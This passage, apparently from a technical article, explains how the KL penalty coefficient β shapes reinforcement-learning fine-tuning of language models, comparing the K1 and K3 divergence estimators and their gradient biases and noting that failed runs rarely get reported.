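|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 76% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
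| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A strong penalty limits accuracy here, which helps explain why large coefficients did badly. The optimum hardly changes for coefficients below 0.1, so any large differences in their results must come from the training process.

The relationship also works in reverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the coefficient that leads to a desired pass rate μ from a reference pass rate p:

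β = 1/[log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p)].

Reaching a 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. The paper argues that a desired pass rate is easier to interpret than β because it means the same thing for every reference model.

As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches the reference restricted to correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reference gives five responses with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The limiting policy gives those three with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their proportions in the reference. A policy that always gives the first response also has a perfect score, but its KL divergence from the reference is 2.3, compared with 0.7 for the limiting policy. Any positive β therefore favours the more varied policy.

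At β = 0, this tie-breaker disappears. Every policy that gives only correct answers has the same score, and which of them training reaches depends on the starting point and the algorithm. A developer who values variety therefore has a reason to keep a small positive β even when the reward is exact.

That reason assumes that training can reach the tilted policy. The same paper tests a toy model that writes three tokens and passes if the first and last match. The model chooses its last token by looking only at the middle one, so it can't represent the tilted policy. It put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences at β = 0.2, and on just one at β = 0.1. Even a model that could represent the tilted policy collapsed when β was very small. So in practice, a tiny penalty may preserve little more variety than no penalty.

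### Why the same β can mean different things

Training code can't add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let ρ be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two most common estimators are

- K1 = −log ρ,
- K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.5 to each of two tokens, and the reference assigns them 0.25 and 0.75. The K1 estimate of the KL divergence is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while the K3 estimate is 0.19 and 0.09. Under the policy, both estimates average 0.14, the true divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used K1, while DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used K3.

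Training depends on the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is accurate. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Each method leaves out part of the full gradient. When the code subtracts the K1 estimate from the reward, the missing part averages to zero. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations of estimator and method, using fresh samples from the current policy.

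| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Incorrect | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average at any β and only adds noise to the updates, so a report could state a coefficient of 0.1 for a run that effectively had no penalty.

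K3 in the loss, the usual choice for GRPO, does restrain the policy, but its force differs from the correct one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare the two forces by treating a whole response as one choice. If training has made a response ten times more likely than it was under the reference, the correct force is log 10, or 2.3, times β, and K3 gives 0.9 times β. If the response is a thousand times more likely, the correct force is 6.9 times β, and K3 gives just under 1 times β. If it is a thousand times less likely, the correct force pulling it back is again 6.9 times β, but K3 gives 999 times β. K3 therefore does little to restrain exploits that have become much more common, and it can pull far too hard on responses that have become rare.

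No fixed conversion factor would make the two versions agree. Setting the gradient to zero with K3 in the loss gives, for responses treated as single choices,

π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(C − r(y)),

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the three responses used earlier, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, this policy gives the third response 48% of the time, compared with 34% for the tilted policy. At β = 0.1 the order reverses, with 94% for K3 and over 99.9% for the tilted policy. The formulas derived earlier for the best β assume the tilted policy, so they don't apply directly to GRPO with K3 in the loss.

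The difference also affects performance. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that using K1 in the reward outperformed using K3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other. The choice of estimator can therefore matter as much as a moderate change in β.

Older samples introduce another bias, because they no longer reflect the current policy's probabilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction that reweights K3 by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. A coefficient tuned without this correction may no longer be suitable once it is added.

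### Missing failures

Published settings mostly come from runs that worked. Suppose ten teams train without a KL penalty and three of their runs collapse. If those three teams add a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 and report only the final run, the literature will contain seven successes without a penalty, three with one, and no failures. A reader could reasonably conclude that the penalty doesn't matter, even though three of the ten teams needed it.

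Readers also can't tell from a single reported value how the developers chose it. They may have compared several coefficients, copied one from an earlier paper, or accepted a library's default. Even if training succeeded, the reason may be another setting, such as a low learning rate, a limit on each update, or early stopping. Copying β = 0.04 from a report reproduces its penalty only if the reward scale, the KL estimator, and the place where the code applies that estimator are also the same.
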